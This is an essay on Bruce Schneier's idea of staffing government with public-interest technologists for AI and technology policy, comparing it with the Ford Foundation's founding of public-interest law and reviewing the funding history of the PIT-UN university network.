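# Bruce Schneier's public-interest technologist model and the staffing of AI governance

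## What Schneier proposes

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist and writer who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit that defends civil liberties online. Since 2018 he has argued that governments, non-profits and the press need far more people with technical training, and that these people need a career path, which mostly doesn't exist. He calls them public-interest technologists. Others had used the term and done the work before him. He added a case for doing it on a much larger scale and an outline of how to get there.

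The proposal is relevant to AI governance, which means making and enforcing rules for AI systems, because a public body that cannot examine a system has to rely on what the developer says it does. But Schneier came to the subject from computer security, and AI is only a small part of his original case.

### The gap between technologists and policymakers

Schneier's book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018) is about what happens when cars, pacemakers and home heating all become networked computers, so that a flaw in software can kill people. Many of his remedies are legal, such as making companies liable for the harm their products do. Bartlett (2018), reviewing the book in *Has Your Toaster Got Cyber-Security?*, summarizes its concluding chapter, "Bring Technology and Policy Together", as two demands, that policymakers understand technology and that technologists get involved in policy.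 Schneier borrows an image of the current situation from the British solicitor Nick Bohm: the arguments of engineers and policymakers "pass through one another like angry ghosts" (Porup, 2018, *Bruce Schneier's Click Here to Kill Everybody Reveals the Looming Cybersecurity Crisis*).

Bartlett, who writes about technology and democracy, also wanted more public-interest technologists, but he found Schneier's two demands lopsided. Schneier was asking clever technical people to work in government, which is different from asking them to understand it. Bartlett would have added that technologists should learn what pressures politicians face and speak in words ordinary people can follow.

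In *Cybersecurity for the Public Interest* (2019), an essay in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Schneier calls for technologists who both understand policy and take part in it. His example is the long dispute over encryption. Police want access to suspects' devices and messages. Nearly all cryptographers reply that nobody can build access for the police alone, because criminals and foreign spies could exploit the same weakness. Schneier agrees, but he grants that police access would bring some security benefit. Keeping everyone out brings a different one, and a society cannot have both. The dispute is therefore partly technical (what a given scheme would expose, and to whom) and partly a choice about which kind of safety matters more. Schneier complains that almost no policymakers understand the technical part and very few technologists understand the policy choice, so legislators sometimes pass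 laws that cannot work.

Schneier mentions AI in one sentence of that essay, saying he would not want to make policy on AI and robotics without a security technologist involved. He gives it a full paragraph in *Technology and Policymakers*, written for the World Economic Forum later in 2019. He says that AI might replace subjective human decisions with fairer and more consistent ones, or might entrench bias and act in ways nobody can explain, and that attackers can hack it in new ways. He argues that deciding where government should step in takes deep knowledge of both the technology and the available policy tools. This is a reason to include both kinds of knowledge in policymaking, but it does not specify how many people a government needs or what they should be able to do.

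### Who counts, and where they should work

Schneier's definition has three parts. A public-interest technologist combines technical expertise with a public-interest focus in one of these ways:

- by working on technology policy;
- by working on a technical project with a public benefit;
- by doing ordinary technical work for an organisation with a public benefit.

An engineer who advises a senator on AI legislation and a person who keeps a housing charity's servers running both count as public-interest technologists. Schneier wants them on congressional staffs, in federal agencies, in non-governmental organisations, in universities, inside companies and in the press. In *Public-Interest Tech at the RSA Conference* (2019), a post about a programme of talks at a large security-industry conference, he lists things a technologist with an ordinary job can do, such as advising governments, teaching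 part-time or pressing for the public interest inside the firm, and adds that some people will have to do this work full-time.

### Supply, demand and marketplace

Schneier draws his account of the obstacles from Freedman Consulting's *A Pivotal Moment* (2016), a study meant chiefly for charitable foundations. Freedman, a Washington consulting firm, interviewed 60 people from universities, advocacy groups, philanthropy and government and collected 26 ideas for what funders might do. It reported that the interviewees agreed on "a stubborn cycle of inadequate supply, misarticulated demand, and an inefficient marketplace". Freedman sorted the ideas by five stages of a working life, from a child's first interest in computing to staff retention. Schneier instead took supply, demand and the marketplace from the quoted sentence and made them the three places to intervene.

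Supply means people able and willing to do the work. Schneier wants every core computer-science curriculum to include public-interest technology, and he wants clinics where students can try the work, like those in law schools. He also wants technology companies to grant sabbaticals for it and to value what people bring back. In *Technology and Policymakers* he adds compulsory courses in ethics, social science and policy for science and technology students, joint degrees, and academic careers in which public service counts.

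To increase demand, Schneier proposes funded jobs across many kinds of non-profit and staff positions in all three branches of government. He would expand and copy the US Digital Service, a unit of engineers that President Obama set up inside the federal government, and Code for America, a non-profit that helps public agencies with their technology. The marketplace matches people with jobs, and his remedies for it are modest: job boards, conferences and skills exchanges. He omits the marketplace from his World Economic Forum essay and discusses only supply and demand.

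Schneier calls demand for technologists the more immediate problem and supply the harder one. Scientists and engineers who want to do policy work today have few places to go, and many of those places lack money or are full of colleagues who do not see the use of a technologist. Employers do not advertise posts that they do not know they need, though funding could change that fairly quickly. But if many posts did appear, too few technologists would want them, and the shortfall would grow as technology spread into more areas of public life. Fixing the shortfall means changing education from childhood onwards and persuading people to accept permanently lower pay. Schneier concedes that the work may never pay as much as a technology firm does. The gap was already wide when Freedman reported that American technology workers earned an average of $100,400 in 2014, about twice the private-sector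 average.

The evidence for putting demand first is thin, but it supports Schneier. Freedman Consulting quotes a government practitioner who had seen many more capable people come forward without matching growth in positions, and who blamed the leadership. It also quotes a technologist at a public-interest group who called the pipeline "empty". They could both be right if many programmers are willing to help but few know anything about policy. *T4SJ Key Interview Takeaways*, the Tech for Social Justice Project's notes from interviews with people who do technical work for social causes, describes such a case. After the 2016 election, many technologists offered to help non-profits. The technology director of a civil rights organisation recalled that most had no policy experience and no idea what to work on, and that managing them would have been a full job. An organisation with no technical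 post could therefore not use their help, even unpaid.

Schneier offers public-interest law, which American foundations paid to establish, and public health as precedents for building a field like this. He points out that health policy employs policy specialists who follow the science as well as biologists and doctors who work closely with officials, and that policy schools teach it as its own subject. None of this existed at first, and people lived through terrible epidemics before governments learned to listen to medical experts. He published the comparison in November 2019. Within months, governments with medical advisers were fighting over school closures, and the kind of expertise Schneier admires in public health did not settle the part of the dispute about whose losses should count for more.

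### Objections to the label

Schneier acknowledges that not everyone likes the term "public-interest technologist" and defends it only as a decent umbrella term. Freedman's interviewees had already disagreed about it. Some found even a broad definition too narrow, while others thought it too broad to tell a funder which skills to pay for. Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025), who work in the field, conclude in *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* that the term's breadth both defines it and causes problems. They also attribute the label's spread to funding. In 2016, five foundations, including Ford, announced $18 million in grants under that name.

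*#MoreThanCode* (Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues, 2018) provides the fullest evidence on how practitioners see the label "public interest technology". The team interviewed 109 people and held focus groups with 79 more, mostly in the United States. Ninety-six participants filled in a worksheet of terms for the field, circling those they identified with, crossing out those they thought did not belong and adding their own. The final list had 252 terms. Eighteen people identified with "public interest technology", 28 with "civic tech" and 40 with "free software", the most popular term.

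Most participants had never heard of public interest technology. Among those who had, some described its community as mostly white and male, centred on Washington and driven by funders. One, who helps non-profits with technology, said that "public interest" suggested policy, power and privilege rather than work with the communities most affected. Several felt they had to use a funder's vocabulary to describe their work to get a grant. The report's lead author gave the complaint some support, telling MIT News in *3 Questions* that the report's funders call the field "public interest technology". Those funders included the Ford Foundation.

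The word "technologist" was also a problem. A community organiser whose whole job involved technology did not call herself one, because male programmers had made it clear to her that she wasn't. A broadband manager in a rural city thought the word was for people on the coasts. When participants were asked to tick the roles they identified with, 52% chose "technologist". Knodel and colleagues, citing the same study, put the share who did not at roughly 58%, but the study's own count gives about 48%. The Ford Foundation's *5 reasons you might be a public interest technologist* quotes the 52% correctly but then tells readers that they "probably don't identify as a technologist", although a small majority of participants did. It treats readers' reluctance to use the word as a sign that they may belong to the field.

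These numbers are weak evidence. Costanza-Chock and colleagues had no list of the field from which to draw a random sample, and they deliberately sought out women, people of colour and others whom the technology sector tends to exclude, who may have more reason to dislike the label. No term on the worksheet appealed to even half of the 96. Still, the complaint about breadth matters in practice, because someone who funds "public-interest technologists" under Schneier's definition may get web developers for charities when the shortage is of people who can test an AI system for a regulator. The remedy is to name the task and the employer, and to let people call themselves what they like.

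### Who decides what the public interest is

Jesse Thompson raised a harder objection in a comment under *Cybersecurity for the Public Interest* on Schneier's website. Thompson wrote that no human being can reliably say what is in the public interest. Thompson argued that democracies work it out by letting people with different views contend with one another, and that experts placed inside government bring no higher moral understanding.

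In *Technology and Policymakers*, Schneier argues that elected officials have always regulated specialised subjects they barely understood. They have managed this by employing staff who did understand them, or by trusting colleagues who had such staff. In his model, officials still make the decisions, with a technologist on their team, and need not become technical experts themselves. He also asks them to accept well-established scientific findings even when these go against their politics.

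This answers most of the charge that he wants rule by experts, but it is in tension with a remark in the encryption essay that economists drove public policy in the last century and that in this one "it will be technologists". It also leaves the adviser's influence unexamined. A technologist can tell a senator what a police backdoor into encrypted phones would expose, and the senator can then decide whether solving more crimes is worth that exposure. But a senator who depends on one adviser for the facts may not notice where the facts stop and the adviser's own preferences begin. Deferring to established findings helps where they exist, but there may be none yet on how a new AI system will behave once millions of people use it, and competent people disagree. Schneier does not say who should choose the advisers, or what an official should do when two of them contradict each other. A legislature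 could move towards Thompson's contest of opinions by hiring technologists of differing views or making them publish their advice, but Schneier proposes neither.

### From staffing government to owning AI

As of July 2026, the newest essay on Schneier's own list, *Essays in the Category "Public-Interest Technology"*, was from November 2019. How a writer files his essays is weak evidence of what he thinks, but Schneier's essays have also moved to a different question, who should own AI.

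In *AI to Aid Democracy* (2023), Schneier called for a "public option", a language model that government would develop and every citizen could use alongside the commercial ones. It would give the public a source of information independent of the large companies and a place to try out uses that help democracy. He thought that national laboratories, universities and non-profits already had the expertise to oversee it. He was more optimistic about public capacity than he had been in 2019, though building a model is a different job from advising a legislator. In *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* (2023), he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that officials use language models to pick out unusual arguments from the thousands of comments that citizens send in. This proposal uses software to relieve overstretched staff, whereas in 2019 he would have asked for more people.

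Schneier and Sanders later wrote a book about AI and democracy, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they go further on ownership, arguing that the federal government should take over the two leading American AI companies if they fail as investments. The companies' research would continue in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and their data centres would run like public utilities.

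In this essay, Schneier and Sanders do not repeat the 2019 argument for putting technologists on legislative staffs and creating a career path into policy, but they do not withdraw it either. Their plan would still badly need such people. They want the laboratories' best-paid researchers to accept civil-service pay, and say those who object can go elsewhere. Schneier called supply the harder problem because of this same pay gap, which would now apply to some of the most sought-after engineers in the world. He and Sanders also expect Congress to oversee the laboratories more rigorously than investors have, but do not say who on its staff could check the work.

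## Building a profession on the pattern of public-interest law

Schneier believes foundations can create a career path for technologists because they once did so for lawyers. In *Cybersecurity for the Public Interest* he writes that public-interest law did not exist in the 1960s, that the Ford Foundation and others deliberately created it by funding university clinics and fellowships, and that a fifth of Harvard Law School's graduates now go into it. He is right that Ford's money mattered, but several of his details are wrong or too simple, and anyone who wants to copy Ford's approach needs an accurate account of it.

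The term "public-interest law" is about as new as Schneier says, having come into use in the late 1960s, but the work is much older. Freedman Consulting's *Here to There*, a memo based on research for Ford, traces legal aid to the late 1800s, when organisations began helping immigrants with legal problems. Legal defence funds, which bring cases to win rights for a disadvantaged group, followed slightly later. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the legal defence fund of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) both predated Ford's programme. The NAACP's lawyers had already won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. Ford therefore had existing organisations to copy and could cite a famous victory.

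### What Ford paid for

Freedman Consulting dates Ford's large investments to the late 1960s, but Ford began funding training earlier. It gave law schools close to $12.5 million for clinics between 1959 and 1978, according to *Social Justice Advocacy and Innovation* (Trubek, 2018), a history of a public-interest law firm that Trubek helped found in Wisconsin. Law schools then taught mostly doctrine, and the clinics gave students real clients. Ford also founded a national council to press law schools to prepare students for this work.

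The Ford Foundation's pilot legal aid programmes created jobs for lawyers and eventually led to public funding. They became a model for the Legal Services Program, which employed lawyers for the poor as part of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Several people who had led the pilots went on to develop the federal programme. Congress later created the Legal Services Corporation, which still funds legal aid.

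Around 1970 the Ford Foundation began funding a new kind of employer, the non-profit law firm whose full-time lawyers are paid by someone other than the client. The firms it set up included the Native American Rights Fund and the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF). Trubek (2011), in *Public Interest Law*, counts seven such firms for ethnic minorities. Others represented consumers or supporters of environmental causes, large groups that had rarely had their own lawyers.

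Ford also financed three studies of the field. Two of its programme officers described the new firms in a 1972 article. *Balancing the Scales of Justice* (1976), from the firms' trade association, set out how to pay for them. Burton Weisbrod and colleagues argued in an economic analysis (1978), for which Ford gave $500,000, that the firms filled a gap that neither business nor government would fill. Freedman Consulting concludes from these documents that planning is worthwhile. The dates suggest a different lesson, because Ford was already funding firms when it commissioned the research, and Trubek found that it wanted the Weisbrod book as a theoretical justification for a commitment it had made. The studies helped the firms raise money and win respect, but they were not Ford's starting plan, and a foundation that waits for a complete strategy before it funds any posts is not following Ford's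 example.

The trade association also won an early ruling from the US tax authority that gifts to firms representing "underrepresented interests" were tax-deductible, which opened the field to individual donors as well as foundations.

The last step concerned professional norms. Freedman Consulting says that in the late 1980s Ford helped the American Bar Association start a project to promote unpaid work by large firms. Nielsen and Albiston (2006), in *The Organization of Public Interest Practice*, date the project to 1993, so Ford's support may have begun before its formal launch. The project challenged firms to give 3 to 5% of their billable hours, and 138 had accepted by 2005. The association told Ford that unpaid work had become a norm in larger firms, but as a grant recipient it had reason to report success. Schneier goes further, saying that major firms expect all their partners to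 have done some unpaid work. Davis, in *Our Bicentennial Crisis*, a critical report he published as a Harvard law student in 2017, put average unpaid work at major corporate firms below half an hour a week.

### How much of the growth was Ford's doing

Freedman Consulting reports about 92 public-interest law centres at the time of Ford's studies and over 1,000 by 2000. Later in the memo, it says nearly 100 organisations existed before Ford invested, citing the same page of the same 1977 book review. The first version is almost certainly right. The review was of *Balancing the Scales of Justice*, which Trubek cites when he writes that lawyers created ninety tax-exempt firms "within ten years". The 92 centres are therefore a count from the mid-1970s, after several years of Ford's grants.

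The figure for 2000 comes from Nielsen and Albiston, who listed 4,588 organisations that might qualify, drew 1,200 at random and found 270 that did, which implies about 1,032 on the whole list. They warn against comparing this figure with those from the 1970s to measure growth. Their source for 1975, the Weisbrod study, identified 86 firms without trying to find them all, and counted only firms that relied mainly on legal tools. Nielsen and Albiston accepted any voluntary organisation that had at least one part-time lawyer, made some use of courts or hearings and worked for the benefit of outsiders, so an old charity that hired its first lawyer in 1990 would look like a new centre.

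The whole American legal profession also grew, roughly doubling between 1980 and 2000 to just over a million lawyers. Nielsen and Albiston estimate that about 13,700 lawyers worked in public-interest organisations in 2004, or a little over 1% of the profession.

Ford probably sped up the growth of the early 1970s, when foundations supplied 42% of these organisations' income, but the figures don't isolate its influence from other developments at the time. O'Connor and Epstein (1984), in *Rebalancing the Scales of Justice*, date the rapid growth to after the peak of the civil rights movement. Aron and Hufstedler, reporting a survey from 1983–84, point to the many social movements that took up legal advocacy. Conservatives who thought liberals had tilted the legal system in their favour also founded firms, some with corporate money.

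The later changes in funding are better evidence that Ford succeeded, because governments came to pay for much of what foundations had started. By 2004 the foundations' share of income had halved to 21%, while the federal share had risen from 8% to 21% and the state and local share from 1% to 28%. The federal government also set conditions. Under rules introduced in 1996, an organisation that took money from the Legal Services Corporation could not lobby, bring class actions or challenge welfare reform. Nielsen and Albiston found that the organisations it funded had 32 lawyers on average, against 8 for the rest, but spent most of their effort on individual clients and had little freedom to seek changes in the law. A government that paid for AI experts at non-profits could restrict them in the same way.

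### Where the graduates go

Schneier's 20% for Harvard is about right only if public-interest work is defined broadly. Davis found that one graduate in five went into public-interest law, government or education, and Schneier was probably using that figure or a similar one. In *The Conveyor Belt To Corporate Law*, a 2023 column in Harvard's student newspaper, Berman put the share for public-interest jobs alone at 10.1% over three years.

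Harvard Law School's *Employment Summary for 2025 Graduates* (2026) gives nearly the same result. Of 602 graduates, 59 (9.8%) went to public-interest organisations, 15 to government and 3 to education, which makes 12.8% on Davis's definition. Law firms took 383. Another 118 became judges' clerks, and some may move into public-interest work later. ABA Journal's *Fewer law school grads head to government, public interest or clerkship jobs* reports that the number of graduates nationally who entered those three kinds of work fell by about 14% that year, twice as fast as the graduating class shrank.

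Harvard has to subsidise even this. It paid for 19 of the class's first jobs, and according to Harvard Law School's *Employment Opportunities* a separate fund has given about $1 million a year since 2013 to graduates entering public service. Part of the problem is that, half a century after Ford's grants, the profession still has fewer posts than people who want them. Berman cites a Harvard professor who studies legal careers as saying that the top public-interest jobs are much harder to get than jobs at big firms. Schneier likewise says that hundreds of lawyers apply when the ACLU advertises one badly paid post.

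For computer science, Schneier says the share going into public-interest work is "basically zero". The 2025 results of the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American university departments cover 1,515 new American PhDs whose employment was known. Of these, 61.7% went into industry, 32.2% into universities and 2.9%, or 44 people, into government. Fortune (2025) reports a higher private-sector share, 70%, for AI-related doctorates in 2023.

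Government's share of new computing PhDs is small but not zero, and slightly larger than its 2.5% share of Harvard's law graduates, excluding jobs in the courts. The comparison is too favorable to computing, because "government" includes every kind of technical and research job, and only some of those 44 people can be working on policy. CRA has no separate category for non-profits, where the gap with law is probably widest. Its figures also cover only doctorates, while Schneier was talking about computer-science graduates in general, most of whom never earn one. His claim may well be close to the truth for them, but he gives no source.

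### Which steps would work for technologists

Freedman Consulting lists several differences between the two professions, each of which makes part of Ford's programme harder to repeat. The differences in licensing and schooling most affect the clinics and the norm of unpaid work. Ford could reach future lawyers by funding a limited number of law schools, and the bar association could then appeal to the firms that hired them. Programmers learn in many ways, including on their own, and no single body can speak for them. The problem is smaller for AI specialists with research training. Fortune reports, using 2022 data, that American universities awarded 4,854 AI-relevant doctorates, and a funder could reach most of the recipients through their departments.

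When the federal government adopted the idea of the Ford Foundation's pilots, it also helped that officials already understood what lawyers do and the pilots' leaders understood public programmes. An agency that has never employed an AI expert may not be able to tell a good pilot from a bad one, or know what job to advertise when the foundation's money runs out. A funder would therefore have to work with the agency's managers as well as the experts.

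Freedman Consulting also says that lawyers deal with questions of justice every day, while technologists can do their jobs without thinking about them. That should make recruiting for clinics and fellowships harder, but the obstacle looks minor, because the firm's researchers found plenty of technologists who were keen to do public-interest work. A legal education also doesn't keep people in such work. Davis reports that the share of Harvard law students planning to work for law firms or businesses rose from 35.4% at admission to 63% by graduation.

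Being able to move easily between sectors would matter for fellowships and for unpaid work by companies' staff, because people are more willing to leave a well-paid job if they can return to one. Freedman Consulting thinks lawyers have a clear advantage here and points to the guides and advisers that help them switch. Few lawyers seem to use them to leave large firms for public-interest work. Davis found that, of the Harvard graduates who were at large firms three years after graduating, only 7.2% were in public-interest organisations nine years later.

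Freedman Consulting suggests that technology companies lend their staff, as law firms do for pro bono work. *Creating a “Great Pro Bono Practice”*, a note in the *California Law Review*, examines how the interests of the firms, their lawyers and the non-profits can conflict. The conflict would be worse if an AI company lent engineers to the agency that regulates it.

The last difference the memo gives is that law had many independent public-interest organisations for a funder to build on, while technology had very few. This claim relies on the memo's mistaken use of the 1977 figure. Law already had the ACLU, the NAACP's fund and legal aid, but most of the new firms appeared during the years of Ford's grants. A lack of organisations at the start is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism than Freedman Consulting suggests.

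The memo omits a more serious difference, which is power. A lawyer can take a government agency to court, where the agency has to answer and a judge can order it to change what it does. Some laws also make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, and the founders of public-interest law expected such lawsuits to provide part of their income. A technologist can usually only advise. An engineer may find that an AI system wrongly denies people benefits, but the agency using it can accept her report and change nothing. She can publish her findings or testify about them, which sometimes works, but only if someone else decides to act.

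This affects the founding of organisations more than any other step. Ford's grants paid for lawyers who could force a decision, whereas a free-standing group of technologists with the same funding would produce reports. Technologists have more influence when their employer has legal powers, such as a regulator that can demand access to an AI system or a non-profit whose lawyers can sue over what the engineers discover. A funder with a limited budget would do better to add technologists to organisations like these.

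Courts also gave public-interest lawyers a way to handle disagreement about what the public interest is. Critics in the 1970s called the new firms self-appointed and unaccountable, and Jesse Thompson later raised a similar objection to Schneier's experts. But the tax authority gave conservative firms the same tax status as liberal ones, and the two sides could argue before a judge. Technologists who disagree about an AI system have no equivalent forum.

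### A licence for technologists

In *Afterword*, the closing essay of a book on public problem-solving, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Darren Walker propose a credential that public-interest technologists lack. They want these technologists to form a licensed profession skilled in "design, data, and delivery". A global body would issue the licences, and candidates would qualify through education and, above all, hours of service. At the time, Slaughter headed New America, a Washington think tank, and Walker headed the Ford Foundation. Both trained as lawyers, and they concede that the analogy with law is imperfect.

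Slaughter and Walker call the idea "From CPA to CPIT", after the certified public accountant. But accountants' and lawyers' licences are valuable partly because some work is reserved for people who hold them. The law requires a licensed accountant to audit certain companies' books, and courts let hardly anyone but a licensed lawyer represent a client. Slaughter and Walker do not propose to reserve any work for their technologists. An agency that sees no need for a technologist would have no reason to hire a licensed one, and a global body would have no authority to stop people from practising without its approval.

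The proposal also differs from the legal model in that its licence would depend on service to the public. A corporate lawyer and a legal aid lawyer hold the same licence, which certifies that they can practise law, whomever they serve. The new body would have to decide which work counts as public service, including, for instance, whether an engineer who helps the police read encrypted messages is earning hours towards a licence. Requiring hours of service would also favour people who can afford to work for little or nothing.

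A credential that tested the skills for a particular job could still help an employer that wants to hire a technologist but cannot judge the applicants. A legislature could go further and require independent audits of certain AI systems, each signed by a qualified auditor. That would create paid work, and the ability to refuse to sign would give auditors some of the power that lawyers get from being able to sue.

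## Training public-interest technologists in universities

The Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN) aims to increase what Schneier calls supply. It grew out of a hiring problem at the Ford Foundation. According to Slaughter and Walker, Ford could not find enough technologists in 2013 who were suited to working with the organisations it funds. *A Future of Failure?* (2013), by Freedman Consulting, described what kept technical graduates out of public service. Ford then joined the MacArthur, Open Society, Mozilla and Knight foundations in a partnership called NetGain, which chose the "tech talent pipeline" as the first problem it would work on. The foundations paid for fellowships, courses that combined computer science and law, and journals where academics in the field could publish. The $18 million of grants announced in 2016 came from this partnership.

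A later report, *Building the future*, focused on universities and argued that programmers should learn to understand social workers, and public servants to think more like engineers. Twenty-five university presidents met to discuss the idea. The Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), managed by New America, followed in March 2019 with 21 members, from Harvard to Miami Dade College.

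### What members promise and what the grants buy

The founding members made five promises, listed in the Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push*. They would develop courses and hire faculty across disciplines, set up clinics and internships, help graduates who chose public-interest careers despite their debts, and support faculty who worked in the field. They would also share data so that the network could tell whether these efforts worked.

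Active members of PIT-UN have lighter duties in 2026. The university's leadership must sign a statement, and a representative must join two online meetings a year. The university must also send people to a policy workshop and a working group. The listed duties don't include starting a course or reporting what graduates do.

The signature is meant to secure university leaders' support for faculty members. Andreen Soley, then PIT-UN's director, explained in Siegel Family Endowment's *Public Interest Technology University Network* (2023), a case study by one of the network's funders, that faculty members were already doing the work but needed help from the top. Universities often credit a course's enrolment to a single department, so a computer scientist and a lawyer who teach together can cost one of their departments money. They need a president or provost to change that rule.

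Most of the money was awarded through the Network Challenge, an annual competition for members. The application form in PIT-UN's *PIT University Network Challenge* (2023) called for letters from partners, a plan with deliverables and a budget. It allowed 500 words on impact and 750 on justice, equity, diversity and inclusion. Some proposals first had to win an internal university competition. Case Western Reserve University's *PIT-UN Year 5 Network Challenge (2023)* (2023) invited faculty to compete for the right to apply, and offered up to $25,000 of university money towards a large bid if another part of the university matched it. The largest grant available that year was $180,000.

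The New Venture Fund, a charity, holds the money that the foundations give for PIT-UN. It acts as fiscal sponsor, meaning that it receives grants and signs contracts for projects that are not charities themselves. The fund makes a subgrant agreement with each winning university.

New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology* (2019) describes the 27 projects in the first round of funding. MIT set up a clinic whose students would complete eight hours of online training and take a test, then help city agencies find where they were vulnerable to cyberattack. Princeton planned summer internships at consumer-protection agencies. The City University of New York designed a summer programme for students about to enter college.

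Two of the 27 descriptions mention AI. The Pardee RAND Graduate School was to write a curriculum on AI ethics for its students and researchers. Georgetown University's Ethics Lab and its Center for Security and Emerging Technology were to run AI ethics workshops for three fellowship programmes that place people in government technology policy. Georgetown's plan was good because the participants were already heading for jobs where they could use the training. But Slaughter and Walker, writing after the summer of 2020, still described the workshops as a pilot, and a few ethics sessions would not teach someone to test an AI system.

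The Harvard Kennedy School's project, on digital government in general, produced a clearer result. It began in 2019 as a plan to bring together teachers from policy schools and from governments' own training programmes. In New America's *2019 PIT-UN Grantees on Teaching Through a PIT Lens*, David Eaves, who taught at the school, explained that most of his students were not technical but would become managers, who needed to notice "when is someone leading them on". By 2021 the partners included the Canadian and Singaporean civil-service colleges. According to Lusk (2021), in *Public Interest Technology University Network*, they had identified eight skills that public leaders need and published a master's-level syllabus for anyone to use. Training the people who hire technologists may increase demand for technologists as much as supply, because officials who can tell a sound AI adviser from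 a salesman have more reason to employ a good adviser.

### Keeping a course going

A grant can start a course, but someone has to keep teaching it, and American universities mostly reward other work. Academics usually come up for tenure, a permanent post, about six years after they are hired, and research universities base the decision heavily on published research in the candidate's own discipline. Running a clinic for a city agency takes time away from that research and may never lead to a paper.

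Lusk, of Boston University, surveyed PIT-UN's members in the summer of 2021, and 42 of the 43 replied. Forty percent named barriers between disciplines among their biggest hurdles, and the same share named a lack of faculty with both technical and public-interest expertise. One respondent said it was hard even to find a department for such faculty.

A few universities have changed what counts toward tenure. San José State told Lusk that it had added criteria for "scholarship of engagement" to its tenure rules. Slaughter and Walker describe another approach, in which a group of universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, creates public-interest technology posts outside the tenure system and adds public-interest material to existing teaching. This is quicker, but posts without tenure are easier to cut when a grant ends, and the incentives for other faculty stay the same.

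Jasmine McNealy, of the University of Florida, has studied these obstacles by interviewing faculty and staff at American member universities, as well as funders and others connected to the network. She defines policy as "a complex assemblage of issues, processes, procedures, and restraints", which includes both written rules and how administrators and funders set and enforce them. This broad definition is useful because a provost's approval is not enough. A university can officially support public-interest technology while its tenure committees ignore it, and a foundation that funds new courses but never existing ones also shapes what a university teaches. Because McNealy interviewed people inside the network, her study is better evidence of how the obstacles work than of how common they are. She added an epilogue in December 2025.

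PIT-UN's *Our Impact* also reports a workshop at the network's 2025 summit, where Quincy Brown and Kenneth Wright led members through ways to bring tenure criteria closer to PIT-UN's goals, so members were still working out the criteria six years after the launch. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2026 Bulletin* (2026) suggests that departments agree with new faculty soon after hiring on how their work will fit into their advancement, a modest step that a department could take at once. It also proposes a database of reformed rules for other universities to copy.

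### More members, less money

The members Lusk surveyed cited lack of funding more often than any other hurdle. Nearly three-quarters were using PIT-UN's grants, more than used any other source. This worried her because most members were large research universities that could have sought federal money. PIT-UN's grants began to shrink soon afterwards.

Grants to members peaked in 2020 at nearly $4 million, according to New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost as Major Foundations Invest* (2020). William & Mary, which won two grants in 2021, put that year's total across the network at $3.61 million. Case Western Reserve put the 2022 total at $2.3 million, though PIT-UN's website now lists that round under 2023. The actual 2023 total was $1.5 million, according to New America's *PIT Funding Opportunity* (2024). For 2024, New America's *The Public Interest Technology University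 Network* announced just under $1 million for 10 projects, while PIT-UN now reports just over $1.3 million for 13. Three late additions would explain the difference, and the average grant is about $100,000 in both counts.

| Year | Grants | Total | Average grant | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27 | $3.1 million | $115,000 | 21 |
| 2020 | 25 | nearly $4 million | nearly $160,000 | 36 |
| 2021 | 31 | $3.61 million | $116,000 | 43 |
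| 2022 | 18 | $2.3 million | $128,000 | 43 |
| 2023 | 14 | $1.5 million | $107,000 | 63 |
| 2024 | 13 | just over $1.3 million | $100,000 | 63 |

PIT-UN cut the number of grants more than their size. Every member won funding in 2019, but in 2023 there were grants for fewer than a quarter of members, and the money available per member had fallen from about $148,000 to about $24,000. The network may also have become more dependent on the Ford Foundation. Seven foundations and corporate funds paid for the 2019 round, whereas Ford's *Core support for the Public Interest Technology University Network Challenge Fund* (2024), a one-year grant of $1 million, was equal to about three-quarters of the 2024 round.

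The legal precedent had much more money behind it. Ford spent $12.5 million on law school clinics through grants that ended in 1978. Even if all of it is counted in 1978 dollars, that equals nearly $60 million in 2023 dollars, about four times what PIT-UN had awarded by then for all projects. PIT-UN's 2024 round, shared among universities across the country, was not much larger than the roughly $1 million that Harvard Law School's fund gives each year to its own graduates entering public service.

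### The network in 2026

PIT-UN is still running and is legally a project of the New Venture Fund. It took applications from new members in February 2026, after a pause in expansion, and scheduled its annual summit for October 14 in Los Angeles (PIT-UN, *The Public Interest Technology University Network*). The count of 63 members dates from 2023, before PIT-UN introduced yearly renewal forms. Ford's $1 million grant ended in June 2025.

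PIT-UN lists no Network Challenge awards after 2024. It has moved to smaller grants on set themes, mainly for career fairs and hackathons, short events where teams of students build software. The newest version of the hackathon is the "PITathon". PIT-UN's *The Future PIT Workforce 2027 Y5 Community-Centered PITathon Request for Proposals* (2026) offers $15,000 to $18,000 for a 2027 event, about a tenth of the largest grant available in 2023. The organisers must let the people affected by a problem define it, pay them for their time and include them in the judging. Algorithmic accountability is one possible theme. PIT-UN warns against proposing AI as the solution to problems that need human judgement and trust.

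These conditions address a weakness of hackathons, whose software often goes unused after the event. Winning teams can also apply to a summer laboratory to develop their work. But the conditions involve a lot of administration for $18,000, including monthly meetings with PIT-UN, a survey within ten days of the event, and mid-grant and final reports. PIT-UN will not fund an event whose main aim is to recruit for employers or build students' portfolios. This may protect the community partners, but it means that a grant under the heading "The Future PIT Workforce" cannot be mainly for helping people find jobs.

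### From courses to careers

By late 2023, PIT-UN had funded more than 145 projects, including smaller awards outside its main competition. That October, six member universities held career fairs that drew nearly 1,400 students and more than 150 employers. Lusk's team found over 1,300 related programmes, research centres, clubs and other resources at the network's 43 members.

Many of the 1,300 may have arisen independently of PIT-UN, since Lusk counted broadly, including ordinary data-science degrees, and had no earlier count for comparison. Only 28 used the name "public interest technology", and only Arizona State offered a degree in it. Three-quarters of the members named AI as a technical focus of their teaching, but the team found just 46 programmes, centres and clubs with AI or machine learning in their titles.

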